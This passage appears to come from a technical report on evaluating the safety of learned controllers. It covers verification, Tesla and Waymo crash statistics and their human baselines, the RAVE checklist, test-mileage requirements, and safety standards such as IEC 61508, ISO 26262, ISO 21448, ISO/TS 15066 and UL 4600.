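On the obstacle task, the original controller had no unsafe rollouts, but verification found a possible violation at the third step. The sampled runs almost never reached some of the cells that Kresse and colleagues then changed. Those cells may contain a rare failure that sampling missed, or the boxes used in verification may have been so large that they included states the car could never reach. A failed verification therefore doesn't prove that a controller is unsafe.

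A certificate covers only its own starting region. The second docking controller passed without repair for starting positions 70 to 120 metres from the dock along each of two axes. From a circle of starting points 130 metres from the dock, the same controller was unsafe in 4.4% of 1,000 rollouts. Both results are correct, but a report that mentioned only the certificate would omit the unsafe rollouts.

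The guarantee also depends on the equations that describe the machine. In the car-following task, the car in front never changes speed, the sensors are exact, and the controlled car can brake at up to 100 metres per second squared relative to the car in front. An ordinary car can manage only about a tenth of that, so the certificate would not apply on a real road. The calculated boxes must also contain every possible motion, including motion between decisions, and errors in the verification software could cause them to miss some.

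Sampling needs no such equations and works for controllers that verification can't yet handle, such as large networks that act on camera images. Kresse and colleagues tested systems with only two to four state variables. Where verification is possible, it gives much stronger evidence than a sample with no violations, because it can find a failure too rare to appear in 1,000 rollouts. Developers still need runs on the real machine to check the model, and the rule of three applies to those runs.

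## Crash statistics of automated cars and the choice of baseline

Automated cars have the largest public record of any learned controllers in everyday use. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had reported 271 million miles without a human driver by September 2026 (Loupia 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). Tesla claimed 6.4 billion miles for its supervised system in late 2025. US companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports. Warehouse and factory robots seem to have no comparable public record.

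Dividing crashes by miles gives an absolute rate, but few readers know whether one injury crash per million miles is good. They need a baseline, usually the crash rate of human drivers, which varies widely with the conditions. Human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile on San Francisco's streets as on Phoenix's. New cars crash less than old ones, and sober drivers less than drunk ones. The definition of a crash matters at least as much, since a crash can mean anything from a scraped bumper to a death. A fair baseline therefore has to match the automated cars on road, place, vehicle, driver and crash definition.

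### Tesla's supervised system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, while a human driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In November 2025 Tesla claimed that cars using FSD had seven times fewer major collisions than the average US car. Tesla mostly uses "major collision" to mean one that sets off an airbag. The next table uses figures from *New Tesla FSD safety data*, in which Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, examines the claim.

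| Cars | Miles per major collision | Major collisions per million miles | Relative reduction with FSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teslas using FSD | 8.9 million | 0.11 | |
| Teslas driven by hand, with active safety features | 5 million | 0.20 | 44% |
| US average | 1.5 million | 0.67 | 83% |

These appear to be highway figures, since Koopman gives Tesla's US average away from highways as 505,000 miles. Cars using FSD go 5.9 times as far between collisions as the US average, but only 1.8 times as far as other Teslas with features such as automatic emergency braking. Someone who owns a Tesla and is deciding whether to use FSD needs the second ratio.

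A Reuters (2026) investigation published on 28 May described a more basic problem with the ratio of 5.9. Tesla counted its own crashes by airbag deployment, but took the US average from federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Many tow-away crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, repeated an earlier Tesla comparison using airbag crashes on both sides, Tesla's figure fell from ten times the distance between crashes to about three times. If the same correction applies to the highway figures, 5.9 becomes about 2, close to the ratio against Tesla's own cars.

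The comparison has other flaws, so Benedetti did not conclude that FSD is three times safer. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, so much of the difference in crash rates may come from safety features that most new cars have. Drivers also choose when to use FSD, and according to Tesla's data they use it mostly on highways. They may switch it off in heavy traffic or bad light, when crashes are more likely.

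Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. The longer window matters because a driver may take over in a dangerous situation and still crash ten seconds later. If the longer window raised FSD's collision count by a fifth, the ratio of 1.8 would fall to about 1.5.

On 16 June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal put these criticisms to NHTSA in a letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They also cited Koopman's point that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that transmits the data. He knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. The senators asked whether NHTSA had ever checked Tesla's claims, and noted that companies don't have to report how far their cars drive.

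The objections affect Tesla's two comparisons differently:

| Objection | FSD against the US average | FSD against hand-driven Teslas |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag crashes compared with tow-away crashes | inflates the ratio about threefold | does not apply |
| Newer cars compared with an older fleet | applies | mostly does not apply |
| Five-second window | applies | applies |
| Drivers use FSD on easier roads | applies | applies |
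| Data lost in severe crashes | lowers only FSD's count | lowers both counts |

Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the "most direct and statistically valid" because the same equipment records every crash. It says the US average only reinforces the result. It chose the tow-away database because the alternatives cover either all police-reported crashes, about 72% of which cause only property damage, or only fatal ones. It admits that its assumptions could raise or lower the US average, but calls FSD's benefit "clear and undeniable".

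Tesla is right to prefer the comparison within its fleet. But its explanation doesn't address the main complaint, because the tow-away database also records which crashes set off airbags, and Tesla could have used only those. The US average for highways is also based partly on Tesla's own data. The federal data have no matching split by road type, so Tesla assumed that the difference between highway and other driving is the same for all US cars as for hand-driven Teslas.

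Some of Koopman's objections are weaker. He argues that Tesla's split by road type conflicts with federal figures by a factor of 5.7, but he compares deaths on rural and urban roads with collisions on and off highways. His conclusion that the report shows nothing useful about FSD's safety still seems fair. The 44% reduction compared with hand-driven Teslas could easily come from easier roads and the short window, although FSD may also have a benefit that these data can't isolate.

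Tesla did not answer Reuters' questions in May, and NHTSA referred questions about the safety claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment. Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026) reports that Tesla again did not respond after the senators' letter, and that NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter. Neither seems to have published a fuller reply since.

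Tesla has meanwhile raised its claim to nine times fewer major collisions. The critical newsletter Motorhead argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026) that FSD's record is getting worse, partly on the grounds that miles per collision have fallen in Tesla's own reports. But the share of FSD miles driven on non-highway roads rose from 36% to 42% over the same year. Given Tesla's US averages for the two kinds of road, that shift would raise the collision rate by about 7% even if the cars drove as well as before.

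Tesla's report gives no separate figure for deaths. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three more deadly crashes found in federal filings in November, but the redacted records leave out much of what happened.

### Waymo's figures and its human baseline

Waymo's cars carry no human driver, so nobody on board can prevent a crash by taking over. Waymo publishes its mileage by city, identifies the crashes it counts and compares its crash rate with that of local human drivers. The next table covers 220.6 million miles to March 2026. The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages and its numbers of avoided crashes. The intervals are approximate and assume that the human crash rate is known exactly.

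| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 156 | 863 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 66 | 371 | 82% (77% to 86%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 3 | 50 | 94% (82% to 99%) |

By September, after 271 million miles, Waymo claimed 841 fewer injury crashes, a reduction of 82%, as quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Those figures imply that about 185 injury crashes did happen. The reduction in serious crashes had reached 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). All these figures include crashes that other drivers caused.

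To build the baseline, Waymo starts with police records and mileage estimates for the areas where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This weighting can change the baseline substantially. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, reports that when the company opened its commercial service across San Francisco, its cars moved into busier districts where the expected human crash rate was over 30% above the county average.

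Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that drivers fail to report 32% of them to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.7 per million miles and the reduction would be 73% instead of 82%. The correction is reasonable, but it relies on a national estimate, and reporting may differ between cities. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so it probably understates those reductions somewhat.

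Waymo still can't match the human baseline to its own driving by time of day, because public mileage data are yearly averages. This matters because human crash rates are higher late at night. The baseline also includes every kind of driver and cars of every age. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used insurance claims to make a stricter comparison with drivers of the newest cars.

Results by city show how much a percentage depends on the local baseline:

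| City | Waymo miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 80.6 million | 0.57 | 2.03 | 72% |
| San Francisco | 67.1 million | 0.70 | 7.25 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 51.8 million | 0.91 | 2.42 | 62% |
| Austin | 15.8 million | 0.70 | 3.35 | 79% |
| Atlanta | 5.4 million | 0.93 | 6.60 | 86% |

Waymo's absolute crash rate is lowest in Phoenix, but its percentage reduction there is the second smallest. Atlanta has the highest absolute rate and the second largest reduction, although its rate is based on only about five crashes. San Francisco may be a harder place to drive, in which case Waymo deserves credit for its low rate there. But someone who read only the percentages would wrongly think that Waymo's cars were more dangerous in Phoenix than in San Francisco.

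Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about eight such crashes in Los Angeles, fewer than three in Austin and, according to a Waymo statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), roughly 1.2 in Atlanta. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 30% chance of having no such crashes in Atlanta, but less than one chance in 1,000 in Los Angeles.

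### The insurers' independent count

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tried to make the crash definitions for driverless and human-driven cars comparable. Until mid-2025, companies had to report almost any contact involving a driverless car, including scrapes that no human driver would report to the police. The researchers read descriptions of 736 incidents, asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one, and judged 22% to be reportable or possibly reportable.

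After exclusions, 64 crashes by driverless Waymo cars remained in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, according to Carrier Management (2026). Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

The result depends on which incidents are counted. Between 17% and 19% of the driverless Waymo incidents passed the test for being counted, so the rate for all incidents must have been about seven per million miles. A critic could compare that with the human rate of 4.06 and say that Waymo crashes 70% more often than people do.

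The insurers' results for individual cities differ sharply from Waymo's. The insurers found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, though the sample was small. The insurers' and Waymo's analyses cover different years and outcomes. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the 35% may reflect inconsistent police reporting. If drivers or police in San Francisco leave many minor crashes unreported, the recorded human rate there is too low and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

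The insurers' study still relies on Waymo's own mileage, and two of its three authors had earlier written guidelines with Waymo staff. Its coding is subjective, although at least two authors had to agree on each case. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as concluding that these cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". This seems right for injury crashes on the streets studied. In January 2026, before the study appeared, the transport researcher David Zipper wrote that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was safer than the same trip with a human driver. His doubt is now harder to sustain for Waymo, but it still applies to companies that publish no mileage.

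### One robotaxi record, several ratios

Tesla also runs robotaxis, which at first carried a human safety monitor. By mid-January 2026, they had been in 14 reported crashes in Austin over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) credits the mileage-based estimate to the news site Electrek and reports that the cars crashed nearly four times as often as human drivers. *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) gives the same ratio and a second one of about eight, which uses a different baseline. The next table adds two baselines from the insurers' study.

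| Baseline | Miles per crash | Crashes expected in 800,000 miles | Tesla's 14 crashes relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's figure for minor collisions | 229,000 | 3.5 | 4.0 times |
| Estimate that Gioino attributes to NHTSA | 500,000 | 1.6 | 8.8 times |
| Human drivers, police-reported crashes | 246,000 | 3.2 | 4.3 times |
| Driverless Waymo cars, all reported incidents | about 140,000 | 5.7 | about 2.5 times |

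The absolute rate is 17.5 crashes per million miles in every row. It is based on only 14 crashes, so its 95% interval runs from about 10 to 29, and even the fourfold ratio could be from about two to seven.

None of the baselines is a good match. In one of the 14 crashes, a car backed into an object at 1 mph, and in another, a bus and a stationary Tesla collided. Human drivers seldom report such events, so the first three ratios probably exaggerate the difference. The comparison with Waymo uses reports from driverless cars on both sides, but Waymo's come from earlier years, when companies had to report more minor contacts, so the comparison favors Tesla. Tesla's monitors may also have prevented some crashes. The evidence suggests that these robotaxis were doing worse than Waymo's, but it doesn't support a precise multiple of the human rate.

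Motorhead counts 43 robotaxi crashes by the end of September 2026. Of these, 24 happened during nearly two million miles driven without a monitor, a rate of about 12 per million miles. This rate is lower than the January figure, though the intervals overlap. In five of the 43 crashes, a remote human operator was driving the car. Tesla still reported its automated system as engaged, so even the number of crashes caused by the learned controller is open to dispute.

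### The RAVE checklist

Researchers from Waymo, Cruise, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and several universities have tried to standardize these comparisons. Their *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) makes fifteen recommendations for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, which compares a deployed fleet's crash record with a baseline.

The first and most important step is to match the human data to the fleet data in both the types of crashes and the exposure. A study can restrict the data, for example to airbag crashes on surface streets, or reweight the human data to fit where the automated cars drive. It also has to count vehicles the same way in both datasets. A fleet operator counts each of its cars that crashes, so a collision between two human drivers must count twice in the human data. Nationally, the rate of crashed vehicles is 1.8 times the rate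 of crashes. If a researcher counted each human crash only once, a fleet that is 44% safer than human drivers would look no safer.

The checklist also recommends that researchers give confidence intervals, test how much their results depend on doubtful choices and, where doubt remains, choose the option that makes the automated car look worse. They should favour outcomes they can measure directly, such as airbag deployments. Tow-away crashes can mislead because an automated car may need a tow after a light knock to a sensor. Researchers should also avoid using minor crashes to predict serious ones, because the two often have different causes.

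The last recommendation is to state crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, because the expected number of crashes is proportional to crashes per mile. Going from one to two million miles per crash prevents 500,000 crashes in a trillion miles, while going from eight to nine million prevents only about 14,000. Tesla's report uses miles per collision.

The checklist covers cars that drive themselves without supervision, so Tesla's FSD report is not strictly within its scope. But matching crash definitions and being conservative are sensible for any safety comparison, and the 5.9 ratio meets neither standard. Waymo says its studies follow the checklist, which is some assurance, though Waymo staff helped write the checklist.

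### How many miles are enough

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation argued that test driving alone could not prove automated cars safe before release. Deaths per mile are so rare that even a large test fleet would need years to collect enough evidence. The US rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to do this. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

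The US rate in 2024 was 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, according to Scanlon and colleagues' paper on scientific consensus. This lowers the first requirement to 250 million miles, which Waymo has now passed. But the calculation assumes no deaths in those miles, and Waymo's main table combines deaths with serious injuries. A single death would raise the requirement to about 395 million miles. The 1.20 rate also includes freeways and country roads, and Waymo advises against comparing its cars with a national average.

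Waymo was driving more than four million miles a week in mid-2026. At that pace it would need almost 40 more years to estimate its death rate to within 20%, though its fleet is growing fast. Kalra and Paddock's argument therefore still holds for deaths, but no longer for injuries, since 156 crashes are enough to estimate Waymo's injury rate to within about 16%.

Their largest figures are also less discouraging if automated cars are much safer than people, because billions of miles are needed only to show a small improvement. If Waymo's true death rate were a tenth of the US rate, it would have about a 90% chance of driving 395 million miles with no more than one death, which would be enough to show that its rate is below the human one.

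Tesla has already logged 6.4 billion miles, which is on the scale that Kalra and Paddock had in mind. At the US fatality rate, that many miles would involve about 77 deaths, enough for a fairly precise estimate. But Tesla doesn't publish the number of deaths, and human supervisors shared the driving, so we can infer little from those miles about how FSD would perform alone.

### Attentive and careful drivers as baselines

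An average human driver is a weak standard in one respect, because the average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. Waymo has therefore also compared its system with NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), a model of a driver who is never tired or distracted and who brakes or swerves as soon as such a person reasonably could. techyes' *Waymo pitted its autonomous vehicles against a virtual superhuman driver* describes how Waymo ran the system and the model through simulated crashes.

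This baseline works for individual conflicts but not for crashes per mile. Nobody records how many miles people drive while fully attentive, so there is no crash rate for attentive drivers to compare with Waymo's 0.71. The comparison for individual conflicts also depends on the simulation and on Waymo's assumptions about reaction times.

Koopman prefers a "careful and competent" driver as the baseline, one who also adjusts to the surroundings before anything goes wrong. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) applies the different standards to a crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. A child ran out from behind a parked SUV near a school at drop-off time, and a Waymo car braked but hit the child, causing minor injuries. Waymo argued that a human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. The car did well by the standard of an average driver, or even of an attentive one who reacts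 only when the child appears. A careful driver, however, might have slowed down earlier, on seeing double-parked cars, a crossing guard and other children.

The stricter standard is harder to apply. Careful drivers differ in how much they slow down near schools, and anyone who judges a crash afterwards can always say the car should have gone slower. Companies might also keep their cars off busy streets for fear of blame. Changing Lanes takes these objections seriously but replies that the signs of danger in Santa Monica were obvious beforehand, and proposes explicit rules for places such as school zones. This answer seems right for situations engineers can specify in advance, but it leaves ordinary streets without a clear standard.

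### Who is hurt in the remaining crashes

A large average reduction in crashes can still leave some people worse off. If 100 of Waymo's 156 injury crashes had involved pedestrians, the total would still be an 82% reduction, but pedestrians would be worse off, because human drivers would have injured them in only about 81 crashes. Waymo publishes enough detail to check for this.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
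|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 340 | 13 | 96% |
| One vehicle into the rear of another | 139 | 73 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 81 | 6 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 56 | 9 | 84% |
| With a motorcyclist | 38 | 6 | 84% |

Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all seem to have benefited about as much as other road users. Rear-end crashes make up 47% of Waymo's remaining crashes, compared with 16% of crashes for human drivers. The insurers found that Waymo's cars rarely run into the vehicle ahead, so in most of these rear-end crashes another driver probably hit the Waymo.

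In crashes where an airbag deploys in any vehicle, one deploys in the human driver's own car about two-thirds of the time, but in Waymo's car only about one-fifth of the time. A larger share of the remaining severe impacts therefore falls on people in other vehicles, who did not choose to ride in a robotaxi. Their risk has still fallen, since crashes with airbags deployed only in other vehicles are down by more than half, but the risk to Waymo's own passengers has fallen further.

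Those who think that beating the average driver is enough argue that waiting causes harm. US roads killed 39,345 people in 2024, and each month without a safer system adds injuries that it could have prevented. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, complains that the public expects automated cars to be flawless while accepting the human record. The argument is strong for a fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes, but weaker for one that barely beats the average. Suppose attentive drivers crash half as often as the average driver. Switching to a system that crashes 30% less than average would raise their risk by 40%, while switching to one that crashes 82% less would cut it by nearly two-thirds.

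The argument against waiting also doesn't justify leaving a known, fixable fault in place. Koopman points out that regulators can order a recall for a specific dangerous behaviour even when a vehicle's overall crash rate is acceptable. Federal investigators have been looking into Waymo cars that illegally passed stopped school buses. These violations don't add to the crash rate unless someone is hit, and the crashes Waymo avoided at intersections would not help the family of a child who was. Comparing a fleet with the average human driver can show whether it reduces injuries overall, but deciding whether its behaviour around school buses is acceptable requires a count of how often it passes them illegally.

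## What safety standards and regulators require to be reported

US companies have to report only crashes, so their reports don't show how often cars illegally pass school buses. Some other rules set a maximum failure rate or a maximum force, while others require manufacturers to disclose the remaining risk or report incidents in service. Most of these rules contain little about learned controllers, so applying them to a neural network takes some interpretation.

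### Maximum failure rates in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for electronic systems that protect people from machinery and industrial plant. It covers safety functions, such as a laser scanner that stops a robot when someone comes near. A dangerous failure is one that leaves a safety function unable to do its job. According to a manual from Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, the whole system's hourly rate of dangerous failures must stay below a limit that depends on the safety integrity level (SIL), which runs from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest.

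The 2010 edition has two scales. Failures per hour applies to functions that work continuously or are needed more than once a year. The probability of failure on demand applies to functions needed once a year or less. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), a set of slides from the 61508 Association, lists the values for this second scale. The last column below is calculated.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free hours to show the hourly limit |
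|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3 million (342 years) |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30 million (3,420 years) |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300 million (34,200 years) |

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour takes about 30 million hours (3/10⁻⁷) without a failure. A thousand machines running day and night would need almost three and a half years, and one failure would raise the total to about 47 million hours. For hardware, engineers therefore calculate the rate from data on how often each component fails and how many of those failures the system detects.

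The slides also give a target risk reduction for each level on the demand scale, such as 100 to 1,000 times for SIL 2. Engineers derive this relative measure from an absolute one. Suppose a tank would overfill once a year without protection, and its owner can tolerate one overfill in 500 years. The shut-off system must then make overfilling 500 times rarer, which requires SIL 2. Robotics papers usually report the reduction achieved without first stating a tolerable rate.

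In the first warehouse test, U entered the keep-out zone about 22 times an hour, so the hourly SIL scale applies to N. N's 95% reduction in violating episodes compared with U, a factor of 20, might otherwise suggest SIL 1. N entered the zone 1.8 times an hour, which is 180,000 times the SIL 1 limit if every entry counts as a dangerous failure.

A sensible warehouse operator would add a scanner that stops the robot at the line. Suppose the scanner just meets SIL 2 and fails dangerously once in a million hours. After such a failure, N would enter the zone after about half an hour on average, and T after about an hour. Unprotected entries would therefore begin about once in a million hours with either controller. The choice of controller would mainly affect how many entries followed before someone noticed the broken scanner.

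### What counts as evidence for a learned controller

IEC 61508 requires more than a low failure rate. According to ABB, another equipment maker, verifying a safety integrity level also involves the hardware's fault tolerance and its "systematic capability", which concerns design mistakes. Most violations by a learned controller count as design mistakes, since no part has worn out and the network would output the same action again given the same input.

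For software, the standard relies on development methods such as written requirements, reviews and traceable tests, and it calls for more of them at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). These methods are hard to apply to a network's weights, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement that a reviewer could check. The standard's tables of software techniques mention artificial intelligence only as a way to correct faults, and they recommend against that use at SIL 2 and above.

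An annex to part 7 does allow statistical evidence for existing software, using the same arithmetic as the table above. The tests must be independent and follow the same distribution as real operation, and the testers must be able to detect every failure. A warehouse log with 50 episodes per layout, or a collision detector that misses most contacts, would not meet these conditions. Retraining would also weaken the evidence, because the old record describes a different network.

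ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, gives more specific guidance but contains no binding requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can handle Class I, Class II needs additional methods to establish the required properties, and Class III has no known adequate methods. Many deep networks presumably fall into Class II or III.

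The report also distinguishes the roles AI can play. A network that makes the decisions inside a safety function faces the greatest scrutiny. A network outside the safety function can still affect it, for example by changing how often the function has to act, and N would have this role in a warehouse with a scanner. The demands are lower still if developers can show that the AI is completely separate and has no effect on the safety function.

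The report discusses testing, monitoring and redundancy for learned components in a safety function, as well as supervisors that keep their outputs within limits. This guidance is more permissive than the 2010 standard, but a violation count from a simulator would still be only part of the evidence. ISO and IEC have planned to turn the guidance into requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) calls for developers to argue that their AI components are safe, supported by evidence about the training data as well as test results.

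### Severity classes and hazards without a fault

ISO 26262, the standard for faults in the electronics of road vehicles, makes the required rigour depend on how bad the outcome could be. In the 2018 edition, engineers list the hazards that a malfunction could cause and rate each on three scales:

| Scale | Lowest class above zero | Highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S1, light or moderate injuries | S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries |
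| Exposure | E1, very rare driving situation | E4, more than 10% of operating time |
| Controllability | C1, at least 99% of drivers could avoid harm | C3, fewer than 90% could |

The standard converts each combination into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. In the standard's table, combinations whose three class numbers add up to 10 get D, 9 get C, 8 get B and 7 get A. Hazards with lower sums need only ordinary quality management. Suppose a fault could steer a car into oncoming traffic. If the outcome could be fatal (S3), the situation is common (E4) and drivers could rarely recover (C3), the sum is 10 and the hazard gets ASIL D. If the situation instead made up less than 1% of operating time (E2), the sum would be 8 and the level B.

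Exposure here means how often the car is in the situation, regardless of how often the fault occurs. The fault rate is considered afterwards, and ASIL D sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures per hour that would violate the safety goal. A severe hazard therefore has to be rarer, and engineers can't offset it with several mild ones as they could in an averaged score. A driverless car also gets little credit for controllability, because only other road users might still avoid the harm.

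ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so it would miss many of a learned controller's violations. A network can fail to recognise someone carrying a large mirror even when every component works as designed. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards like this under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It divides driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

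The manufacturer chooses an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of harm, and derives a testing target from it. An annex to ISO 21448 shows how to do this by multiplying the rate of hazardous behaviour by the chance that it leads to harm:

rate of harm = rate of hazardous behaviour × P(dangerous situation) × P(nobody avoids the harm) × P(severe outcome)

Suppose the tolerable rate of harm is 10⁻⁷ per hour. If someone is in the way 1% of the time, fails to get clear 10% of the time, and then suffers severe harm 10% of the time, the product of the probabilities is 10⁻⁴. The controller may then behave hazardously once in 1,000 hours, and showing this would take 3,000 hours without such behaviour instead of 30 million. This reduction in testing depends entirely on the three probabilities. If people are actually in the way 10% of the time, the true rate of harm is ten times higher than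 the rate inferred from the tests. Even with the original probabilities, N's 1.8 entries an hour would be 1,800 times the allowed rate.

### Force limits for robots that work beside people

For robots that share a workspace with people, ISO/TS 15066 (2016) limits how hard a single contact may be. It sets maximum forces and pressures for 29 points on the body, mostly based on the onset of pain. Part 2 of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, took over these limits in its 2025 edition. Some of the force limits are:

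| Part of the body | Clamped or pressed | Brief impact |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | no permitted value |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N |

The specification treats an impact as a collision with a spring, which lets engineers turn a force limit into a speed limit:

v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

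Here F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_H and m_R are the effective masses of the body part and the robot. For the chest, the specification uses a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. A robot with an effective mass of 10 kilograms could therefore move towards someone's chest at up to about 0.63 metres per second.

These limits apply to each contact separately, so one hard blow is a violation however many other contacts are gentle. They are more specific than the single 200-newton limit in SafeVLA-Bench, which for a hand is too high if the hand is trapped and lower than necessary if it is only briefly knocked. Robotics researchers could use the table almost unchanged if their simulators modelled contact accurately.

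The force limits apply whether the controller is learned or written by hand, so a separate safety function can cap the robot's speed and force without anyone having to understand the network. But the limits do not cover everything a learned controller might do wrong, such as gently putting a bottle of acid on the edge of a shelf.

### Who must be told about residual risk

ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014), which advises writers of safety standards, defines residual risk as the risk that remains after risk reduction measures. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe product may still have some risk. Among risk reduction measures, the guide ranks safer design first, then guards and other protective devices, then information for users. A scanner is therefore preferable to a warning about the keep-out zone.

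ISO 14971 (2019) requires medical device manufacturers to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each hazardous situation, reduce the risks, and compare the remaining risks with criteria set in advance. If a residual risk is too high and further reduction is impractical, the manufacturer may argue that the medical benefits outweigh the risk. The manufacturer must then judge whether all the residual risks together are acceptable. If they are, it must tell users about the significant ones in the documents that come with the device.

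This rule would cover an insulin pump with a learned controller. It is stricter than research practice because the manufacturer has to tell users what can still go wrong, even if the new pump is much better than the old one. But it doesn't prescribe a numerical format, so the manufacturer could warn in the manual that the pump "may cause low blood glucose" without giving the percentage of time below range. A patient could learn less from that warning than from a good research paper.

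UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument that supports each safety claim with evidence. Koopman, whose analysis of Tesla's data appears in the previous section, led the original drafting. The standard explicitly covers machine learning. It sets no maximum crash rate, so the manufacturer has to state an acceptable level of risk and defend it.

UL 4600 also links claims to safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show whether a claim still holds in use. Suppose N's developers claim that at most one episode in 10,000 contains a violation. A site with 50 robots that runs 43,200 episodes a day should see at most about four violating episodes a day on average. The alarm threshold could be ten, because even at the highest rate the claim allows, ten or more would occur on only about 1% of days. At N's measured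 rate of 2%, the site would see about 864 violating episodes on the first day, far above the threshold, and the claim would fail.

Such an indicator can catch problems that the original test missed, including those caused by a change in the warehouse or software. Its weakness is that the manufacturer chooses the claim, the indicator and the threshold. A vague claim, such as "the robot rarely enters the zone", would be hard to refute.

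### How much exceedance the voltage standard tolerates

EN 50160, the European standard for public electricity supplies, allows some values outside its normal range. Under the 2010 text, a low-voltage supply meets the main requirement if 95% of its ten-minute average voltages in each week are within 10% of the nominal value, which is 207 to 253 volts for a 230-volt supply.

A week has 1,008 ten-minute periods, so 50 of them, or just over 8 hours, may be outside the range. The standard does not require these periods to be spread out, so a house could receive 200 volts for 70 minutes every evening and the supply would still meet the rule.

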